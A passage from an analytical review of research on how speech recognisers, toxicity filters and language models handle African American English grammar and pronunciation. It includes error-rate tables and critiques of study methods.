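| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The words were the same, so the difference must have come from how people said them or from the recordings. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in the acoustic models, probably because they had been trained on too little Black speech. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which Alicia Wassink and colleagues compared ethnic dialects in the Pacific Northwest and also attributed the gap to phonetic factors rather than vocabulary or syntax.

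But the test on identical phrases can't show that AAE grammar is harmless, because phrases that White speakers also said are unlikely to contain a null copula or habitual "be". The average perplexity is weak evidence too, because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. Koenecke and colleagues also looked at single phrases with a null copula, and GPT-2 assigned most of them a much lower probability than the SAE versions. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", and "Where they from?" had a perplexity of 570, compared with 20 for the SAE version.

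Grammatical features were also rare in their sample. The average coded snippet had 47 words, with 3.5 AAE pronunciation features and 0.5 AAE grammatical features. Even if the grammatical features caused many errors wherever they occurred, they would have had little effect on an average over all snippets.

Koenecke and colleagues had compared pronunciations of the same words, whereas Martin and Tang compared two uses of one word that sound alike. They found every "be" in the CORAAL interviews and sorted them by hand into 376 cases of habitual "be" and 2,974 others, such as "wanted to be a lawyer". Then they ran the recordings through Google's recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla. They gave each recogniser either the single stretch of speech between two pauses or the speaker's whole turn. The table shows how often each recogniser got "be" right.

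| Recogniser | Recording | Other "be" | Habitual "be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Between pauses | 71.6% | 32.7% |
| Google | Whole turn | 76.9% | 28.5% |
| DeepSpeech | Between pauses | 39.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSpeech | Whole turn | 49.3% | 14.9% |

More context improved Google's recogniser on ordinary "be" but lowered its score on habitual "be" by about four points. A language model trained mostly on SAE could produce this pattern, because the surrounding words would make it favour sentences that SAE speakers would say. However, the drop was only about 16 of the 376 cases, and DeepSpeech improved on both kinds of "be" when it had the whole turn.

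The recognisers also made more errors on the words around habitual "be". When Google's recogniser transcribed speech between pauses, the WER was 55% for the words before habitual "be" and 48% for those after it, compared with 37% and 35% for other uses of "be". Across both recognisers and both lengths of recording, the error rate for words next to habitual "be" was 1.2 to 1.6 times the rate for words next to other uses. Martin and Tang explain how one error could lead to another. If a recogniser writes "cooking" where the speaker said "melting", "rice" becomes a more likely next word than "ice". They found many more errors on both sides of a wrong "be", even after controlling for the speed of speech and background noise. But this correlation doesn't show which error came first, since a wrong neighbour could also cause an error in "be". After they also controlled for whether "be" was wrong,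 habitual use added only a little to the errors around it, and nothing measurable when Google's recogniser transcribed the whole turn.

These results are compatible with those of Koenecke and colleagues. AAE pronunciation features occur in nearly every sentence, so they can account for most of the average gap. Habitual "be" is much rarer but causes more errors where it occurs.

### Forms the recognisers had seldom met

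Joshua Martin, who was first author on the habitual "be" study, also looked at four speech collections that companies and universities use to build and test recognisers: Fisher and Switchboard (telephone conversations), LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and TIMIT (sentences read aloud). His *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021) found that habitual "be" was far rarer in all four than in CORAAL. His 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Florida reached a similar conclusion for "ain't", perfective "done" and "be" in its unchanging form, according to Mojarad and Tang.

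DeepSpeech, the weaker of the two recognisers on habitual "be", was trained on three of these four collections, along with recordings of volunteers and of US public radio. Few speakers in audiobooks or on public radio would say "he be working". Many white Americans also use "ain't", so its scarcity suggests that the collections lack informal speech in general. Later recognisers were trained on far more material, such as the 680,000 hours of internet audio used for OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. More audio does not guarantee enough examples of AAE grammar for recognisers to handle it.

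### Do several features make things worse?

Features of AAE grammar and pronunciation occur together in ordinary speech. Mojarad and Tang asked whether the null copula, a feature of grammar, and consonant cluster reduction, a feature of pronunciation, cause more speech recognition errors together than separately. In consonant cluster reduction, a speaker drops the last consonant of a group, so "test" sounds like "tes'". Speakers of many varieties of English do this, at different rates.

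Mojarad and Tang had already studied reduced clusters in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025). They ran interviews from Washington in 1968–69 through wav2vec 2.0, Facebook's speech recogniser, and found that a reduced cluster raised the WER of the surrounding speech by about three points. One reason may be that shorter words are easier to confuse. "Tes'" differs by a single sound from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". Adding a language model cut the number of wrong transcriptions of the studied words from 12,734 to 8,283, but the effect of reduction did not shrink. The language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews, so it would probably help less with new speakers.

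For the study of November 2026 they took 10,036 utterances from all eight parts of CORAAL, with 223 speakers, and ran them through five recognisers. Their question comes down to a simple equation:

WER = a + c·C + n·Z + x·(C × Z)

C is 1 if the utterance has a reduced cluster and 0 if not, and Z is 1 if it has a null copula and 0 if not. The performance losses from a reduced cluster and a null copula on their own are c and n, and x is any extra loss when they occur together. Suppose a null copula lowers performance by 10 points and a reduced cluster lowers it by 2. The total loss for an utterance with both is 12 points if x is zero and more if x is positive.

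The table shows each recogniser's average WER and the increase in WER associated with each feature, measured in utterances that didn't contain the other feature.

| Recogniser | Average WER | Cost of null copula (points) | Cost of reduced cluster (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny (English) | 28.5% | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
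| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | 9.7 | 0.8 |

The null copula raised the error rate in all five recognisers. The effect of reduced consonant clusters on the error rate was statistically significant only for wav2vec 2.0 large. But the odds that a recogniser got the word containing the cluster exactly right were 1.2 to 2.2 times higher when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster. Some of this difference comes from scoring. CORAAL uses standard spelling, so a recogniser that wrote "tes" for "test", as wav2vec 2.0 often seemed to do, was marked wrong even when it transcribed the pronunciation accurately.

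The two effects were roughly additive. Adding an interaction term did not improve the fit to the data for any of the five recognisers, and the estimates all put the combined effect slightly below the sum of the separate effects. The evidence isn't precise enough to rule out some interaction, because the combined effect could plausibly be up to eight points below the sum or four points above it. Mojarad and Tang ran 30 tests for interactions and found one significant result, when chance alone would produce one or two.

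Even so, all five recognisers were less likely to transcribe a word with a consonant cluster correctly if there was a null copula elsewhere in the utterance. This fits Martin and Tang's idea that errors spread, though speakers who leave out the verb may also have other features that the researchers did not mark.

Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing. One additional error in an utterance of seven to ten words raises its WER by 10 to 14 points, about as much as a null copula does, so the recognisers may often have inserted the missing "is". A 2026 study by Magaro and colleagues, which Mojarad and Tang cite, makes this more plausible. In that study, three modern recognisers did better than human listeners on coherent sentences but only about as well on scrambled words, which suggests that they rely heavily on which words usually follow each other.

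Larger models made fewer errors on average but handled neither feature better. The large wav2vec 2.0 model has over three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the base model and a lower average WER, yet it lost more accuracy on the null copula. The Kaldi system with ten times as much training speech also lost more accuracy on it than the smaller Kaldi system. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, so it is safe to conclude only that there was no sign of improvement.

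The results have other limits. The automatic method for detecting reduced clusters agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%, while the two annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Such noisy labels would make the effect of reduced clusters on recognition errors look smaller than it is. Utterances with and without the verb also came from CORAAL locations in different proportions, so part of the null copula's measured effect may be due to differences between the recordings. The study included only the smallest version of Whisper and no recogniser built around a large language model, so it can't show how the strongest systems of 2026 handle these forms.

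### Five years of new recognisers

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including several versions of Whisper and recent systems from Google, Meta and Nvidia. It compared speakers of standard American or southern British English with people who had learned English as a second language or had other accents from Britain and Ireland. It did not test AAE, so it is only indirectly relevant here, as a test of the common assumption that bigger and newer systems will close accuracy gaps between groups of speakers without special effort.

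For each of eight sets of recordings, they took the accent with the highest average WER and subtracted the WER of a standard accent, American or southern British. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets, and it fell significantly with release date in only two. In one of those two, a comparison of Irish and southern British speakers, the gap grew again over the latest releases, and the newest system's gap equaled the average for the whole period. Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than for a typical accent, but it doesn't explain why most of them didn't shrink significantly.

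Progress was also less steady for the minority accents. The WER on one set for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between one version of Whisper and the next system in the sequence, which Meta had built to cover more than a thousand languages. The changes for American speakers were much smaller. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations reported with the systems accounted for varied accents, so a developer could make a system worse for those speakers without noticing.

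Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures made African American users of voice technology feel "othered", and that many adjusted their speech to get the device to work. If users commonly do this, recordings from voice assistants will contain less AAE than those users normally speak, and a company that measures accuracy on the recordings will underestimate how often its system misrecognizes AAE.

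### Is this tweet English?

Text tools avoid the problem of pronunciation, but unusual spelling often causes errors instead. A language identifier labels a text as English, Spanish and so on, usually from its letter sequences. Many systems run one first and discard whatever it doesn't label as English. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor, who built TwitterAAE, found that these tools labelled AAE-like tweets as something other than English more often than tweets in language associated with white users. Blodgett and O'Connor extended the test to commercial tools in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) and found the gap widest in very short tweets, where a single unusual spelling makes up much of the text. A researcher who used one of these identifiers to collect English tweets would have unknowingly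 excluded some AAE tweets.

After identifying the language, many programs run a parser to analyse the grammar. Blodgett and her colleagues found in 2016 that parsers also did worse on AAE-like tweets. *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2018) includes hand-made analyses of 500 tweets, half of them in AAE.

They used a scheme called Universal Dependencies, which suits the null copula well. It treats "tall" as the central word of "she is tall", with "she" as its subject and "is" as a minor word attached to it. "She tall" therefore has the same structure without the link to "is". A parser trained only on SAE may still misparse it, because its training data rarely includes sentences with a subject and an adjective but no verb. This is a problem for researchers who search real AAE for grammatical features, but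 not for programs that convert SAE benchmarks into AAE, because those programs parse each sentence before changing it.

Tools that detect a single feature can work well if they are trained on AAE. To find null copulas for their 2026 study, Mojarad and Tang trained a version of BERT on 4,545 examples, which they and CORAAL's team had mostly labelled by hand. It classified 299 of 300 test cases correctly, and they still checked its output by hand. Habitual "be" is harder to detect because the same word has other uses. In *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English*, Santiago, Martin and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish habitual "be" from those other uses and reached an F1 score of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the null copula test had equal numbers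 of cases with and without the feature, and real conversation does not.

### Toxicity filters and the people who label the data

Websites use toxicity filters to find insults and hate speech among millions of messages. To build one, a company or research group usually pays people to label several thousand posts as hateful, offensive or harmless, then trains a classifier to imitate their decisions. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou et al., 2025), a review of research on speech technology, lists labelling as one source of harm, because annotators who don't know AAE may mistake its ordinary forms for abuse.

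Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that tweets with markers of AAE were more likely to be labelled offensive in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned this pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or by people who identified themselves as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber reported a similar result in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), after training classifiers on five datasets of labelled tweets.

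Sap and colleagues give the example "I saw his ass yesterday". In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", with no insult. Perspective, Google's toxicity filter, scored this sentence very high for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" very low.

"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) reports an experiment on labelling. Before judging a tweet, some annotators were told its probable dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. Both groups were less likely to call AAE tweets offensive than annotators who had no such prompt. This shows that part of the bias comes from missing context. The new labels may still be wrong, because people who have just been prompted to think about dialect or race may also hesitate to call a truly abusive tweet offensive. Judgements from AAE speakers would be a better standard.

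These studies are weaker evidence about grammar than they seem, because they mostly identified AAE with the model behind TwitterAAE, which judges a tweet by its individual words. A tweet full of slang counts as AAE even if it has no AAE grammar. Harris, Halevy and colleagues separated word choice from grammar in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias ...* (2022). When they removed swear words from AAE tweets, the share that classifiers labelled as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20% to 30%. They also compared tweets with four features of AAE grammar and found similar patterns for all four.

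No single grammatical form stood out as a trigger for the filters, so the evidence points more to word choice than to grammar. But most of the flags remained after swear words were removed, and these could come from other slang, spelling, the subject of the tweet or grammar in general. Comparing pairs of tweets that differ only in grammar would be a better test. Even a reaction to swearing would produce bias, because a filter that treats a friendly swear word as abuse will make that mistake more often with people who use such words among friends.

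Newer filters have the same weakness. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods ...* (2024), Resende, Nery and colleagues tested Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source filter, on tweets, YouTube comments and transcripts of speech. Heavy use of AAE expressions led to higher toxicity scores even when speakers were discussing nearly the same subject. Language model developers also use automatic filters to decide which web pages are good enough to train on. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Deas and colleagues, which found that common filters of this kind removed AAE more often than mainstream American English.

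## How well language models recognise and write African American English

A language model can understand a message in AAE and still reply only in SAE, or in an AAE that no speaker would use. Researchers separately test how well models recognise AAE forms, how often they write them, and which dialect they assign a higher probability. By November 2026, the best model tested could identify the forms fairly reliably when asked about one form at a time, but no model tested wrote them at the rates that speakers do.

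ChatGPT and related models could already interpret some AAE grammar in 2023. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues collected 346 AAE texts, from tweets to hip-hop lyrics, and AAE speakers wrote an SAE version of each. The researchers then had models translate in both directions. Most models wrote more convincing SAE than AAE, but their SAE often lost the meaning or tone of the original. The models generally interpreted "ain't", negative concord and habitual "be" correctly, but failed on stressed "been" and on "it" used to mean "there". For example, GPT-4 turned "It used to be broken controllers" into "It used to be that controllers would break".

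Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted ten typical features of each variety in the messages and replies. The AAE messages contained 63 such features and the replies kept 2 of them (3%), whereas replies to SAE kept 230 of 295 (78%). The gap partly reflects the choice of SAE features, which included verb endings such as the -s of "that helps" that almost any reply in SAE contains. Nobody measured how many AAE features a person would have used in replying. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, speakers of the ten varieties rated its replies 9% more stereotyping on average, and they rated GPT-4's imitations 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. In GPT-3.5's default style, replies to AAE were not rated more stereotyping than replies to SAE, unlike replies to the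 other non-standard varieties.

### Finding the forms in a transcript

Two later studies asked models to do a linguist's job and mark where a feature occurs. Both report precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Porwal, Rozet and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English*, tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on sentences from interviews. Every test sentence for habitual "be" contained the word "be", and every one for negative concord contained a negative word, so a model could not identify either feature just by finding such a word.

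GPT-4o mini found every sentence with negative concord, but its precision was only 0.78. It wrongly flagged "Because he ain't been back to finish yet", which has only one negative word. Porwal and colleagues suspect that any non-standard form makes a model more likely to report whichever feature it is asked to detect, though they had too few cases to test this. Adding labelled examples to the prompt lowered precision for negative concord to 0.47. For habitual "be", examples raised GPT-4o mini's recall from 0.65 to 0.86, but about a third of the sentences it flagged were still false positives. Without examples, Llama found 4% of the habitual cases.

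Older and simpler tools did better. A classifier trained to detect habitual "be" reached an F1 score of 0.92, and a short set of hand-written rules for negative concord reached 0.99. The comparison favours these tools because the researchers built and tested them on the same kind of data. The researchers also generated about 3,500 of the roughly 3,700 habitual sentences by copying the structure of real ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the copies.

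De Timmerman and colleagues tested newer models on longer passages. They used the 100 five-turn interview segments described earlier, in which a linguist had marked the null copula, habitual "be", negative concord, missing verb endings ("when he come down here") and "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing"). They asked each model about one feature at a time, repeated every question five times and took the majority answer. In a second round, they told the models that their answers included too many false alarms and had them write their own prompts. The table gives averages over the five features.

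| System | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Researchers' | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Model's own | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Researchers' | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Model's own | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Researchers' | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
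| GPT-4.1 mini | Model's own | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on CORAAL in 2022 | None | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The language models missed few cases but raised many false alarms. Gemini without reasoning found every segment with negative concord, but was right about only a third of the segments it flagged. Letting Gemini reason at length before answering raised its F1 score on that feature from 0.50 to 0.88. With the researchers' prompt, Gemini with reasoning also found all 12 segments with habitual "be" and raised no false alarms.

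The null copula was harder. The same model found all 30 segments that contained it but wrongly flagged 20 more. The models' mistakes included "we was" and "it was four of us", both of which have a verb. A model also cannot quote a missing word. When the models had to quote evidence for features they had correctly detected, they chose the right turn at least 98% of the time for negative concord, but only 59% to 92% of the time for the null copula.

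Gemini's perfect score on habitual "be" is compatible with the poor results of Porwal and colleagues, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a newer model and its test was easier. Many of the randomly chosen segments probably contain no unchanging "be". The 0.91 may also be slightly too high, since the researchers had learned about the false alarms from the same 100 segments. Even the first-round score of 0.84 is higher than that of the classifier trained on CORAAL. All these scores measure agreement with one linguist, and no AAE speaker checked the labels.

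### One tweet, two labels

A model could detect every feature in a tweet and still misjudge what the writer feels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this on six openly available models, which labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral in its original AAE and in Gemini's SAE translation. The paper's own measure, explained earlier, counts only tweets with stable labels, meaning those whose label stayed the same when Gemini translated the SAE back into AAE. The table shows how often the labels agreed, as percentages. The paper does not report the middle column, which is the share of tweets with stable labels. It is calculated from two published figures, by dividing the share of tweets that got the same label in all three versions by the AAE–SAE agreement among tweets with stable labels.

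| Model | Original AAE and SAE | Original AAE and back-translated AAE | Original AAE and SAE, tweets that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.9 | about 95 | 86.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.4 | about 94 | 82.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 79.5 | about 91 | 81.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 78.0 | about 97 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 49.1 | about 46 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8 | about 50 | 52.5 |

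Four of the models gave the same label to two AAE versions of a text far more often than to an AAE version and an SAE version. Gemini made the second AAE version from the SAE one, so any meaning lost in translation to SAE should be missing from both. Something about the dialect therefore seems to have changed the labels, though Gemini may have restored slang that carried some of the tone.

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, the two models with the worst scores, give much weaker evidence of dialect bias. They changed their labels about as often between two AAE versions of a tweet as between AAE and SAE, so they were inconsistent under any rewording. The researchers conclude that the predicted sentiment depends on dialect for 13% to 48% of tweets with stable labels. The lower part of that range, up to about 21%, is better supported.

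### Tweets and life stories in AAE

Dunlap and McCoy asked three models from 2024 to write AAE, then compared how often seven features appeared in the models' text and in speakers' own usage, drawn from CORAAL and a sample of TwitterAAE. Each model wrote batches of 250 tweets in AAE and 1,000 monologues in the voice of an African American man or woman from a named city. The table shows how often each feature appeared in the tweets, per 10,000 sentences.

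| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ain't | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Null copula | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Perfective "done" | 13.5 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 3.3 |
| Multiple modals | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Double comparatives | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The models distorted AAE in different ways. In its tweets, Llama used "ain't" more than three and a half times as often as people did, while GPT-4o mini used it less than half as often. Llama also overused "done" and nearly left out habitual "be", while GPT-4o mini did the reverse.

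The next table gives the rates for the monologues, compared with CORAAL.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ain't | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Null copula | 355 | more than people | 291 | 633 |
| Habitual "be" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Perfective "done" | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Multiple modals | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
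| Double comparatives | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o mini wrote "ain't" about seven times in nearly 98,000 sentences of monologue, although it used the word freely in tweets. The tweet prompt asked for AAE by name, whereas the monologue prompt only described an African American speaker and asked for natural conversation. The monologue figures therefore measure how a model makes such a person talk. Many African Americans speak SAE, so a model isn't wrong to write it for an African American character, whereas the people in CORAAL are there because they speak AAE.

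Where the models did use AAE, they seem to have relied on stock phrases. In the monologues, Gemma used "ain't" with the subject "it" at about eight times the human rate, while Dunlap and McCoy found no cases of "ain't" with "he" or "she" in any model's text. The ten monologues they read from each model also repeatedly featured single-parent homes, violent neighbourhoods, and young people who escaped through basketball or the military. The tone of these stories was cheerful. GPT-4o mini had the highest average score on an automatic measure of positive feeling, about twice that of the real interviews.

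### How far to trust the counts

Dunlap and McCoy checked their counting program on about 500 hand-marked sentences from CORAAL, and its accuracy ranged from 96% to 100%, depending on the feature. For double comparatives it was 99%, but at the rate the program itself found, 500 sentences should contain

500 × 3.7 / 10,000 ≈ 0.2

double comparatives. The probability that a random sample of that size contains none at all is about 83%, and a sample without any can't show whether the program would notice one.

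The 99% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the counts. It implies about five mistakes in 500 sentences. If these were false alarms, the program's false alarm rate in the test was 27 times the rate at which it flagged double comparatives, rightly or wrongly, across all of CORAAL. If they were missed cases, double comparatives must be far more common than the table shows. Most likely the test sentences were not a random sample, in which case the 99% doesn't apply to the rest of the interviews.

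The count of multiple modals is similarly doubtful. The reported rate of 25.9 per 10,000 sentences works out to about 280 cases in roughly 1.3 million words, or more than 200 per million. Coats confirmed about one per million in North American speech on YouTube. AAE speakers may well use the form more than other Americans do, but not 200 times more. People being interviewed often restart a sentence, as in "I could, could", and a program that looks for two modals together may count such repetitions. If so, the models' shortfall on multiple modals in the monologues is mostly a counting error.

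The tweets are a better test of the rare forms, but the counts are very small. The program found 29 multiple modals and 15 double comparatives in the human tweets. All three models had lower rates. Llama wrote 7 multiple modals, compared with the 8 or 9 expected at the human rate, a difference that chance easily explains. Gemma wrote only one, which is a clearer shortfall.

The program appears to have miscounted the null copula. According to the paper's list of subjects, it reported a missing "is" or "are" in CORAAL more often after "him" and "me" than after "he". AAE speakers say "he tall", not "him tall", so the program was probably counting ordinary SAE phrases such as "I saw him running". GPT-4o mini's high rate in the monologues, 633 against 355, may therefore not show any overuse of AAE.

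Counting features per sentence also distorts the comparison, because the sentences in Gemma's tweets were about a quarter shorter than people's and so had less room for any feature. Per character, Gemma used slightly more habitual "be" than people did, although the table shows it using less.

The counts of "ain't" are the most reliable, because a program can hardly miss the word or confuse it with another. Llama overused it in the tweets and GPT-4o mini almost never used it in the monologues, and both differences are too large for sentence length to explain. Both models are small and date from 2024, and nobody has repeated the count on the strongest models of 2026.

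### Continuing a conversation

De Timmerman and colleagues gave the models the same 100 interview segments, named the next speaker, and summarised in one line what that person went on to say. The instruction did not ask for AAE or mention dialect. Each model wrote 50 versions of each next turn, 5,000 turns in all. The researchers then used the classifier trained on CORAAL to look for the same five features in these turns and in the 100 that people had actually spoken.

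| Source of the next turn | Turns with at least one AAE feature |
|---|---|
| People | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 5.0% |

The model that was best at detecting AAE wrote the least of it. The detection prompt named and defined a feature, so the model only had to apply the definition, whereas in the writing test it had to choose the dialect itself, and that choice depended on what its training had made likely. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that reasoning training makes a model less likely to write AAE because it relies on mathematics and code, which people write in standard English. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison rests on one pair of Gemini settings.

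The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 turns, and a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 22% could produce 14 cases in 100. The gap between people and Gemini with reasoning is fairly certain, but the gap between people and GPT-4.1 mini could be small. Habitual "be" was almost absent from the human turns, so the test can't show whether the models use it too little.

Two features of the design may have widened the gap. The summaries were in SAE (for example, "recalls living in Bladensburg"), and a model could borrow their wording. The classifier was trained on human AAE from CORAAL, so it may recognise AAE more readily in those speakers' words than in a model's writing. However, the models had five turns of real conversation to imitate, which is more help than most chatbot users give and may have narrowed the gap.

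The models' use of AAE varied widely between segments. Gemini with reasoning used AAE in only 37 of the 100 segments, and typically in 2 of the 50 versions of each of those. In a handful of segments, a model used an AAE feature in 46 or more versions. The 50 versions of a segment also resembled one another closely. On BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences described earlier, each version's average score against the other 49 was 0.71 for Gemini without reasoning, 0.82 for Gemini with reasoning and 0.84 for GPT-4.1 mini. Some overlap was inevitable because all 50 had to express the same summary.

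A linguist then compared 200 pairs of turns, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the more natural continuation. Counting a tie as half a win, GPT-4.1 mini won 76% of its comparisons with Gemini without reasoning and 72% with Gemini with reasoning. It also wrote the longest turns, and the longer turn won 72% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, so length may explain much of its success. The linguist did not speak AAE, and speakers might have chosen differently. A later section covers whether speakers want a chatbot to write AAE at all.

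### Which ending is more likely?

Researchers can also measure a model's preference for a dialect without having it write anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two continuations of a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* split each AAE tweet and its SAE translation into an opening and an ending. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the two endings were "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models assigned the SAE ending a higher probability.

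The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the SAE ending. The last column is based on 2,000 tweets that the researchers had set aside for a later experiment on reducing the bias by altering a model's internal activity.

| Model | After an SAE opening | After an AAE opening | After an AAE opening, 2,000 tweets set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 79.9 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| Phi-4 | 79.1 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
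| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 66.3 | 36.6 | 57.1 |

Most of the models adapted to the opening, but still favoured SAE after an AAE one. Phi-4 chose SAE about 19 percentage points less often after an AAE opening than after an SAE one, but still chose it more than half the time. Unlike the others, Gemma 3 usually matched the AAE opening in the main test (63.4% of the time), but it did so only 42.9% of the time on the held-out tweets. Sampling error with 2,000 tweets is about two points, so something else in the set-up must have differed, but the difference is not explained in the paper.

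The result also depends on where the researchers cut the tweets. When they moved the cut, all six models chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening 55% to 66% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the AAE and SAE versions not always lining up word for word. An ending from the other version may repeat or skip a word, and a model may reject it for that reason. This explanation is plausible, but the same problem could affect their preferred cut to a lesser degree. The multiple-choice test therefore can't establish that these models favour SAE after AAE.

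The researchers rely instead on a score made from log-probabilities, which barely changed when they moved the cut. Subtracting one log-probability from another measures how many times likelier one ending is. Using natural logarithms, a difference of 2.3 means that it is ten times likelier. Let A be the advantage of the SAE ending after an SAE opening, and B its advantage after an AAE opening:

A = log P(SAE ending | SAE opening) − log P(AAE ending | SAE opening)

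B = log P(SAE ending | AAE opening) − log P(AAE ending | AAE opening)

The paper defines a score for matching the dialect in each context. After an SAE opening the score is A. After an AAE opening, matching means choosing AAE, so the score is −B. The paper then subtracts the AAE score from the SAE score and averages over all tweets. For each tweet this gives

A − (−B) = A + B

so the result is the total advantage of SAE endings over both contexts. The researchers interpret a value near zero as matching the dialect. Three invented models show why that is wrong.

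| Invented model | A | B | Score (A + B) | Effect of the opening (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leans to SAE, ignores the opening | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Always matches the opening | 70 | −10 | 60 | 80 |
| Has no preference, ignores the opening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always matches the user's dialect gets the same score as one that never adapts, and a model that ignores dialect altogether gets a perfect zero. The score is a reasonable measure of a general preference for SAE, but it can't show whether a model fails to adapt. A − B or B alone would be better for that.

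The actual scores ranged from 35 for Llama 3.1 to 89 for Gemma 3. Gemma had the strongest general preference for SAE by this measure, although it matched AAE openings most often in the main multiple-choice test. The perplexity results bear more directly on adaptation. After an AAE opening, the SAE ending was easier to predict than the AAE one for all six models, which corresponds to a positive B.

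The researchers sorted the AAE tweets into four groups of features and compared the average scores to see which forms triggered the preference. In all six models, the score was highest for tweets with clause-level features, mainly negative concord such as "ain't nobody". It was lower, but still positive, for habitual "be" and for non-standard helping verbs such as "finna". This agrees with Ziems and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa, in which negative concord caused more wrong answers than most other conversion rules. But it is weaker evidence than theirs about grammar itself, because tweets with negative concord may also be longer, angrier or fuller of slang. Changing only the negative words in each tweet would have isolated the effect.

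Spelling is another difficulty, because unusual spellings lower the probability that any model assigns to the AAE ending, whatever its grammar. One of the paper's two examples of a model "correcting" the dialect offers a choice between "it Would Hang Upp" and "it will hang up". These endings differ in capitals, spelling and one verb form, and neither contains a distinctive feature of AAE grammar.

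The two endings also differed in authorship, since people wrote the AAE tweets and Gemini wrote the SAE translations. Text written by one language model tends to be easy for others to predict, so some of the apparent preference for SAE may be a preference for tidy, machine-written sentences. Comparing the SAE endings with endings from the back-translated tweets would have kept the author the same, but the paper reports no such test.

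## How language models judge people who use the dialect

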